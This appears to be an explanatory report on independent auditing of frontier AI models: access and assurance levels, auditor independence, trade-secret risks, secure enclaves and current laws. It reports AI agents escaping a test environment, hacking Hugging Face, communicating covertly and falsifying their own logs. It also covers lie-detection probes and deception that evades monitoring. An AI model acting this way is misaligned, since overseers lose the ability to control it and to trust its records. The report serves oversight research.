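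An auditor also can't tell from the finished model what its developers intended, which often matters for assigning blame under American law. Around 2017, Facebook's formula for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook didn't detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the formula could have asked about the weighting at the start.

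Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) predicts that findings about a model will go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing ways around its refusals, and that findings about governance will last longest. This is also a problem for open-weight models, because attacks on them improve even though the published file never changes.

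### Can more data make up for less access?

Companies resist giving auditors access partly because they fear losing trade secrets. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues published experiments testing whether auditors could make up for missing access with more data or computing power.

The auditor in these experiments was a probe, a small neural network trained on cases where the researchers already knew the right answer. They varied its access, starting with the model's final output and adding internal signals layer by layer. They also varied the probe's data and its size, their measure of computing power. They ran each combination 64 times.

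| | Measuring bias | Catching false answers from a developer | Detecting lies by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How large is the gap between two groups in the model's average output? | Does the reported answer really belong to the auditor's input? | Did the model lie to the user? |
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
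| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of the probe | 500 to 200,000 weights | 500 to 100,000 weights | About 1,200 to 30,000 weights |
| What helped most | More data and a larger probe | More access | Access to one internal layer |

For bias, the researchers measured the error in the probe's estimate of the gap between the groups. If a model approves 60 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of the other, the gap is 0.15. With all but the smallest probes, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor mostly needs more outputs.

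The second task simulates a dishonest developer. For example, an auditor might submit a loan application that the model would reject, and the lender might return the model's answer to a similar application that the model approves. The researchers chose each substitute to resemble the real input closely and to get the opposite answer with about the same confidence.

The probe's performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

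With access to outputs alone, the probe scored about 0.50 however much data or computing power it had, because a bare "approve" contains no information about the application that produced it. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the internal layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05, bringing the average to only about 0.7. The simulated developer also made the probe's task easier by handing over the genuine activations for the substitute input. A developer more determined to cheat might try to forge activations to match the auditor's query, though Goyal and colleagues think that would be harder than changing an answer.

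If the weights are published, an auditor can avoid this problem by running the model independently, but would still have to show that the lender uses the same model.

For the third task, the researchers used transcripts in which a user asks whether a statement is true. They gave the model hidden instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The researchers gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instructions.

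| Average AUROC for detecting lies | No internal layers | One internal layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 transcripts | About 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On average, adding one internal layer improved the probe's score slightly more than using thirty times as much data. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. But the results varied by model. With only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's Gemma, and on Mistral's model more data could make up for the missing layers. An access rule based on tests of one model might therefore work poorly for another.

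Even a detector with a high score can produce mostly false alarms when lies are rare. One that flags 90 per cent of lies and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest replies has an AUROC of 0.90. If one reply in a hundred is a lie, it will flag nine of the ten lies in 1,000 replies, along with 99 honest replies.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie that weren't in their training data, such as a model pretending not to know something. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model under pressure chose a different answer from its usual one, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. More training data tended to make results on new kinds of lie slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned to recognise signs of an instruction to lie. An auditor doesn't know in advance what form deception will take,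 so 0.67 is probably a better guide than 0.99 to how well such a probe would work in practice.

These experiments are a limited guide to policy. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs each, and a better method might get more out of the same access. "Access" also meant reading internal signals, not fine-tuning the audited models, so the small benefit from deeper layers doesn't suggest that auditors can test for the worst a model can do without having its weights.

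Charnock and colleagues argue that aspects of access don't seem to substitute for one another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find by querying a model, even if the auditor has all the training data. The results on false answers also support this, since no number of queries helped without some view of the internals. But an auditor measuring bias could reasonably accept more queries in place of internal access, so it makes little sense to require the same level of access for every audit.

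### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels for outside tests of dangerous capabilities. They count fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as grey-box access. Their white-box level also lets the evaluator define the error that fine-tuning tries to reduce.

| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Queries, including to versions without refusal training and with filters off; the model's written reasoning | Standing instructions, topics left out of the training data, a list of safeguards and how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
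| AL2 (grey-box) | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, word probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 (white-box) | Adds full access to activations and to the filters themselves | Adds complete internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

In January 2026, they judged that frontier companies could clearly provide AL2. White-box methods had proved most useful on open models, and no outside evaluator had yet tried them on a closed one. Open-weight releases have therefore already helped audits of closed models indirectly, by giving researchers models on which to develop these methods.

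### Levels of assurance

An access level describes what a developer hands over, but not how far a customer or regulator can trust the auditor's conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate that. The cost figures are the paper's own rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Access | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
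| AAL-1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, word probabilities, some company documents and interviews | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2: moderate | Months or longer | Some model internals, samples of logs, records of decisions and incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
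| AAL-3: high | Several years | All models' weights, the training data, safety-related messages, and authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4: very high | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware and inspections at short notice | Entirely new ways to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

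The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, compares its decisions with its written policies, and checks that customers are getting the model being audited. An AAL-3 audit should uncover most concealment. At AAL-4, auditors assume that a well-funded company is actively trying to cheat, and they borrow from methods used to verify arms control treaties.

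Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the largest developers. Even several million dollars a year would be a minor expense for Anthropic. A small developer that gives its models away would find the same bill much harder to pay.

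### Open-weight developers fall outside both frameworks

Brundage and colleagues focus on closed models and say that only part of their proposal applies to open-weight ones. Their definition of frontier AI would otherwise cover the best open-weight models, because it includes anything no more than a year behind the state of the art. They also leave out companies that run other developers' models without significantly extending them, which excludes many of the hosts and businesses through which people use open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues describe levels of access that a developer grants to an evaluator, and mention open-weight models only in passing.

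Neither scale fits a developer that publishes its weights. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets the kind of model access that a closed developer would grant only at AAL-3. But they don't get the written statements about training, the interviews or the information on internal decisions that belong to AAL-1.

An audit of an open-weight developer could spend less effort on arranging access to the model and more on the company's records. The auditor would want to know what the developer tested before release, whether it considered how others might retrain the model, and who approved publication. Checking that customers get the audited model would be harder than with a closed developer, because the auditor would have to repeat the check for every company that hosts the model.

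### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have reasons not to look closely. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on audits in fields such as finance, environmental protection and food safety, and suggests that access may matter only when auditors are also independent.

In a two-year randomised trial of environmental audits, auditors reported more accurately when a central pool paid them than when the companies they inspected did. Other studies found that car owners favour lenient inspectors when they can choose. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well. Many observers think Andersen's fear of losing such a valuable client contributed to accounts that overstated Enron's profits by $1.5 billion.

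Familiarity can have a similar effect. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with businesses they had audited before. Replacing auditors regularly might help, but the evidence is mixed, because auditors learn how a company works and a replacement has to start again. This could be a serious drawback in AI, where understanding a developer's systems may take months.

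Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or an accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Brundage and colleagues also want to move away from payment by the audited company, and call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. They would bar only lead auditors from holding shares in the company, because so many AI experts own such shares that barring the whole team might leave too few auditors. None of the studies of payment concerned AI, but AI auditors would have the same incentive those studies describe, which is the hope of being hired again.

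### Time, scope and the right to publish

In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They had seven questions, agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

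These researchers could investigate inside OpenAI, which published weights would never have allowed. But they had little time, and the company had a say in their questions and could decide what the public would read. An accurate report produced under these terms can still omit the most important information.

Extra access doesn't help much if evaluators don't have time to use it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as enough for most outside evaluations, but evaluators of some Claude models got about a week. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests or repeat failed ones, and tend to find only obvious problems.

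A company that controls the scope can also keep an audit from examining likely problems. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, commissioned an audit that reviewed its documents on only one assessment. The auditor did not independently test the company's data or models. HireVue then required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading the results.

Auditors don't need to publish everything they see. After inspecting an accounting firm, the American board that oversees auditors of public companies keeps certain defects private if the firm fixes them within 12 months. This protects the firm and gives it a reason to act. For AI, Raji and colleagues propose a register with at least a summary of every audit. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and would allow redacted public versions. Full reports would go to boards and sometimes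 regulators. Either arrangement would be better than letting the company decide whether to disclose a finding at all.

People who test published weights mostly avoid these restrictions, but researchers who study a live service have less freedom. When a New York University team investigated how Facebook delivers advertisements, the company demanded that they stop.

### What counts as a failure

Auditors also need to know what to test for. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had access to companies' facial recognition software and tested it regularly, but for years it didn't measure differences between demographic groups. It therefore missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. The agency began measuring these differences after *Gender Shades*, an outside audit, drew attention to them.

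*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats an audit as a statistical test, which forces the people who design it to set a limit and decide what to presume. Suppose a rule says that a hiring tool's selection rates for men and women may differ by at most 5 percentage points. If r₁ and r₂ are the two rates, the tool complies when

|r₁ − r₂| − 0.05 ≤ 0

The auditor has records for 100 men and 100 women. The tool selected 50 of the men and 40 of the women, a gap of 10 points. With so few people, the standard error of the gap is

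√(0.5 × 0.5/100 + 0.4 × 0.6/100) = 0.07

or 7 points. The true gap could plausibly be anything from zero to 24 points, so the data don't show whether the tool breaks the rule. If the auditor presumes that the tool complies, the evidence is too weak to overturn that presumption and the tool passes. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the same evidence is too weak to clear it and the tool fails. With 10,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the standard error would be 0.7 points, and the tool would fail under either presumption.

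The choice of presumption also affects how much a company will disclose. If auditors presume compliance, a company with something to hide benefits from giving them as little data as possible. If the company has to prove compliance, it has a reason to provide more. New York City requires a "statistically significant" bias audit for automated hiring tools without specifying the presumption. This is a serious gap, because a statistical test can only reject a presumption, never confirm it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason.

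Standards for frontier AI are often vaguer than a limit of 5 points, and some are secret, such as the thresholds OpenAI used to judge the danger of gpt-oss. Raji and colleagues recommend precise questions tied to existing law where possible. For example, an auditor could ask whether an advertising system breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, rather than whether it is biased. But they cite evidence that overly detailed rules encourage auditors to tick boxes instead of using their judgement.

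### Who can act on a finding

*Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) argues that access to information doesn't amount to accountability unless someone is also entitled to impose a penalty. That person doesn't have to see the information themselves. An auditor could examine a company's confidential records and report to a regulator, which could then impose a fine without ever seeing the records. So the public doesn't need a model's weights for accountability to work, as long as it has good reason to trust both the auditor and the regulator.

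A single audit finding may not be enough to hold a company accountable. Facebook said it would stop discriminating against minority users in job and housing advertisements, but repeated audits found that it was still discriminating. Someone has to check whether a company has fixed a problem, and a company that expects another audit has more reason to fix it.

The penalty also has to apply to whoever can fix the problem. For a closed model, an order to the developer may be enough. For an open-weight model, someone would also need authority over the hosts and over the hospitals, banks and other businesses that run the model themselves.

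## Can auditors get enough access without trade secrets leaking?

A developer that won't publish its model can still let a few outsiders examine it closely, provided they keep its secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives the company's reasons for doing this. Some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore shows this information to evaluators and relies on them to report their conclusions to everyone else.

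In 2026, evaluators working under such terms learned far more about two leading companies than anyone could by downloading a model. The amount they could share varied, and was smallest where the evidence would have been most valuable to a competitor.

The same fact is often both evidence of danger and a trade secret. For example, an evaluator might want to know whether AI is speeding up a developer's research faster than its safety staff can cope with. The best evidence would include how much computing power the experiments used, which changes to training worked, and how many of those AI had suggested. A competitor would pay well for this information. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), a person who knows of past dealings with the companies said that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

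### How sensitive each kind of evidence is

The ratings below are judgements about a leading developer that sells access to its models. A chipmaker could be much less protective of its weights.

| Evidence | Audit value | Commercial sensitivity | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Low | Moderate | Neither publication nor access, in most audits |
| Weights | High for questions about the model | Very high | Confidential access on the developer's machines |
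| Training data | High for questions about what the model learned | Low for web text, very high for expert-made material | Publish a detailed summary; confidential searches of the data itself |
| Reasoning records | High for incidents and deception | High in bulk, low for short excerpts | Confidential access to all of them; publish excerpts |
| Usage logs | High for the deployed system | High, and private to customers | Publish totals; confidential access to anonymous samples; neither for identifiable conversations |
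| Safety decisions | High for the company | Mostly low | Publish thresholds and conclusions; confidential access to the rest |

An auditor can run most tests on the developer's machines without studying the model's architecture. The one architectural detail an auditor needs to know is whether the model does most of its reasoning in its activations. Many safety checks rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and such a design would make those checks nearly worthless. The developer could disclose the change in a sentence or two.

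Auditors need to use the weights, and sometimes to alter them, but they don't need to take a copy. They don't need a copy of the training data either. An auditor who wants to know how much weapons-related biology the data contains can search it on the developer's computers and leave with only a count.

Large collections of a model's reasoning records are sensitive because competitors can train on them. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train its smaller models, so a few dozen excerpts in a public report would be useless for training.

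Records of safety decisions offer the most audit value for the least commercial risk. OpenAI's secret thresholds for judging the danger of gpt-oss, for example, would not have helped anyone build a model. A company may still want to hide such records because they could embarrass it or help somebody sue. It can do so if its agreement with the auditor lets it remove anything that isn't already public. OpenAI and Anthropic both had a right that broad when METR investigated them in 2026.

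### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI first invited them for two days, then for two more in early August after they raised questions about how it had put together the data it gave them. After they noted that the data was still incomplete, OpenAI invited them a third time and supplied a fuller set.

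By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts showing the agents' actions and unedited reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had been communicating, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 joined the attack. In roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of their own record, so logs can mislead auditors who rely on them.

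The seven agreed questions covered events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The auditors could therefore explain what the agents did, but they had no mandate to judge whether OpenAI had responded properly. They also couldn't query the main model, as Goyal and colleagues noted, so they couldn't test their explanation by putting the model back in a similar situation with one thing changed.

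They also had more material than three people could read. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of the name that one agent had given itself. A hundred short passages are far too few for distillation, though they might reveal something about how OpenAI trains its models. The investigators weren't sure what some of the paraphrased passages meant, and outside readers can't check the paraphrases against the originals.

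METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It said that OpenAI had not redacted anything else important to METR's conclusions, praised the company as very forthcoming, and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". It also admitted that it had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This worry affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

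Some experts told Reuters that, without agreed standards and laws, companies could dictate how outsiders examine their systems. METR's admission supports this concern, because an evaluator that has to be invited back has a reason to be tactful, unlike an inspector with legal powers. But OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they raised problems, and the second time gave them a fuller set of transcripts, which a company intent on controlling the result would probably have avoided.

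### The dispute over embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer's offices and systems. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI said these evaluators should have "editorial independence", Reuters reported.

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied with an open letter setting out its conditions. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), it asked for:

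- the same access to systems, data, tools and offices as a company's internal assessors have
- direct contact with the board
- freedom to publish
- protection from retaliation
- several evaluators at each company, with different specialities and points of view.

Dozens of people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some of the forum's members hope to do this work themselves, so the letter was partly an opening position in a negotiation. But its conditions address weaknesses that researchers have found in audits of other industries.

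Anthropic and OpenAI asked for more control in private than their public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared revealing trade secrets. According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), both were still asking for strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on by 8 October.

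Anthropic replied that it lets evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removes secret details, and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

Neither reply fully answers the complaint. A right to approve a report is editorial control, even if Anthropic applies it only to newcomers. OpenAI's position is closer to its promise, but a lot depends on who decides what counts as a secret.

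The companies also worried that evaluators might carry secrets to a rival. One of Reuters' sources said two precautions were under discussion: company employees could watch the evaluators at work, and evaluators embedded at one company could be barred from working at another at the same time. Watching evaluators would make theft harder, but an employee who thinks a safety test was rushed is less likely to tell them so in front of a colleague. Barring whole organisations, rather than just individuals, from working at two companies at once would make the companies harder to compare.

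Money was another source of friction. Anthropic is paying Accenture, whose AI arm, Faculty, became Anthropic's first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. Accenture is large enough to do without Anthropic's fees, but it may still want to be hired again.

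On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that the six evaluators could publish their conclusions without a company veto. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) emphasised that Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings. METR's next report on Anthropic showed how much these two powers can differ.

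### Conclusions without most of the evidence

METR published the report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work behind it. METR's staff did the equivalent of two and a half people's full-time work for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. That is nearly 140 working days, compared with at most 18 on OpenAI's premises.

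METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

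Readers therefore know METR's estimate but can't judge whether the evidence fits 2 better than 1.3. They may have less reason to trust METR here than on a simple matter of fact, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it.

In a pilot described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed whether AI agents inside four companies might deliberately cause harm. It tested internal models, with access to their reasoning, and reviewed non-public evidence. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but METR says they had no editorial control.

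| | Pilot at four companies | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Anthropic's research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could agents inside the company cause harm on purpose? | What did the agents do, and why? | How much is AI speeding up research? |
| Company's power over the public report | To approve non-public evidence | To redact any non-public information | To redact any non-public information |
| What readers lost | Nothing important beyond what the report notes | Most of the raw reasoning quoted in the private report, and some figures | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

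These differences seem to depend more on what was being investigated than on the companies' attitudes, because Anthropic also took part in the pilot, but three cases are too few to be sure. A company's commercial value depends heavily on how fast it can improve its models, particularly at Anthropic, which earns most of its revenue from models no more than six months old.

Even with heavy redactions, the public learned things it would not have learned from Anthropic alone. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version, which METR read, was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private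 figures that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97.

Seeing Anthropic's private material has also not stopped METR from disagreeing with the company in public. In May, METR (2026) wrote that an earlier risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was weak evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

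### Who else may see the evidence

Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for an unredacted copy of METR's report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, saying the omitted information was highly commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

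Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing the material, but said this was no reason to withhold it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He also said Anthropic's reasoning added to concerns that companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's distinction is sound, since Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR on a similar basis. But each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and the committee would need expert help with evidence that specialists find ambiguous. A second team of evaluators might be a better check. It could study the same evidence under the same confidentiality terms and publish its own estimate without first seeing METR's. If METR estimated 2 and the second team estimated 1.4, the public would learn how much the estimate depends on judgement,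 and no trade secrets would be revealed.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, rather than only an opinion. Cotra, who took part in the OpenAI investigation but writes in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. Most of companies' safety claims are also too vague to verify or disprove. Financial auditors can give a short opinion because accounting rules define what it means, but an AI evaluator who reports only that a risk is low is asking readers to trust a personal judgement.

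Cotra thinks publishing evidence lets scientists outside the industry form their own opinions and lets everyone see which evaluators do careful work. It also lets companies see in detail what their competitors are doing about safety, so they can try it themselves. But companies don't want competitors to learn from their research when it also makes models more capable. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to leave some things out. The OpenAI report, for example, describes the investigators' methods but omits their prompts and code.

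A confidential audit is most convincing when the question has a definite answer and a standard exists, and much less convincing on an open scientific question. For example, an auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests its policy requires before a release, and few people will need to see the test files.

A company can also end voluntary access whenever it chooses. In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to Ruberry (2026), *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

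### How secrets could get out

A developer that gives auditors access risks leaks from accidents and outside attackers as well as from dishonest auditors. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed METR's public-facing systems and tried to get internal data through an entry point left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

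Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, offer a way to match precautions to dangers like these. Their report for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, contains a grid of six types of access and seven risks. The types of access range from sending queries to seeing a model's internals, its training data, the evaluation data or the computing infrastructure. The risks are:

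- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its abilities, for instance by distillation
- tampering with the model
- getting round its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen credentials
- access that continues after it should have ended.

Each combination has a rough severity rating. The grid splits the question of whether to trust auditors into 42 smaller ones, some easy to settle. An evaluator who can only send queries has no direct way to copy the weights, so a cap on queries and a password that soon expires may be enough. An evaluator who can alter the weights needs a machine cut off from the internet. Hurel and colleagues divide the precautions into technical, procedural and contractual ones, and say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for them.

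The ratings come from three workshops and consultations involving a total of 39 experts, not from a count of actual leaks. Google supported the project, which covers only closed models. METR's two incidents fit the grid's categories of stolen credentials and attempted use of an accidental exposure. Neither involved the most alarming-sounding possibility, an evaluator stealing a model.

Model weights are among the easier secrets to keep from auditors because they are so large. If the auditors' computers could send out only one megabyte of results a day, copying the 744 gigabytes of a model like GLM-5.2 would take about 2,000 years. But a valuable training method may fit in a sentence that an auditor can remember, so a company has to protect its know-how through contracts, by choosing evaluators carefully, and by telling them only what they need to know.

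### Supervised rooms, secure enclaves and proofs

The simplest technical arrangement is a supervised room in the company's building, where the auditor works on a company computer with no outside connection and staff check any notes or results before the auditor takes them out. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let representatives of authors who were suing it inspect its training data in roughly this way, on a secured computer at its San Francisco office. METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic also took place on company premises, and Anthropic supplied the equipment. On-site access therefore already works for frontier models, though the auditor has to trust that the company's computers show the real data.

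A secure enclave reduces the need for that trust. It is a computing environment in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The developer and the auditor first agree on a test program. The processor then issues a signed statement identifying the program it is running. Once both sides have checked the statement, the developer sends in the encrypted weights, the auditor sends in the encrypted test questions, and only the scores come out. An agency such as CAISI could use this to test a closed model on its private questions without showing them to the developer.

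Nvidia has sold AI chips with enclave protection since the H100. But in an early trial with Anthropic and Britain's AISI, the non-profit OpenMined used GPT-2 as a harmless stand-in, so the trial showed that the procedure works but didn't test it at the scale of a frontier model. Enclaves suit fixed tests better than investigations in which auditors choose each test based on the last result, because both sides have to approve every new program. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have also broken the protection of several commercial enclaves, and a developer often has physical access to the machines that run its models.

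With cryptographic proofs, auditors would not have to trust the hardware. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short code that only one exact set of weights can produce and that reveals nothing about them. When the auditor sends a question, the developer returns the model's answer with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the answer came from the committed weights without disclosing them. The auditor can check the proof on an ordinary computer. A lender that tried to pass off the answer to one loan application as the answer to another, as in Goyal and colleagues' experiments, could not produce a valid proof. A customer could later ask for a proof against the same commitment to confirm that the live service was running the model the auditor had tested.

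The obstacle is how much computing the proofs require. In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo produced one for a model with 13 billion weights in just under 15 minutes, and Kimi K3 has more than 200 times as many weights. For frontier models, these proofs are still prototypes. A developer could perhaps produce them for a random sample of answers, provided it couldn't tell in advance which answers the auditor would pick.

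Secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs can show that a particular program ran on particular data, but not whether the test was a good one or whether a manager read the result and released the model anyway. An auditor still has to read the company's messages and talk to its staff to find that out.

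## What do laws and official schemes now require?

At the end of 2026, an auditor who wants to read a developer's messages or interview its staff usually still needs the developer's consent. European law gives a regulator some power to demand evidence, and Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. Otherwise, the laws mostly require developers to publish documents they write themselves.

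| Regime | Who it covers | What they must disclose or open | Open-weight developers | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Technical documentation and a summary of training content; above the threshold, also risk assessments and incident reports | Partly exempt below the threshold | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
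| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency reports, serious incidents within 15 days | No exemption | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | No exemption | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
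| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as New York, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | No exemption | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An external auditor, internal controls and a board review | No separate terms | None in law |

The "operations" in the table are the arithmetic steps a computer performs during training. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens, then by six. For the first version of Apertus, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 6 × 10²⁴, below both thresholds. A model with 100 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens would need 2.4 × 10²⁵, which would trigger the extra European duties but not the American laws. If a model uses only some of its weights on each token, the estimate counts only the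 weights used.

### The EU's exemption for open-source models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. A developer that publishes the weights and architecture under a free and open-source licence is exempt from the first two duties. The exemption does not apply if the model poses "systemic risk". Article 51 presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, though the developer can contest the presumption.

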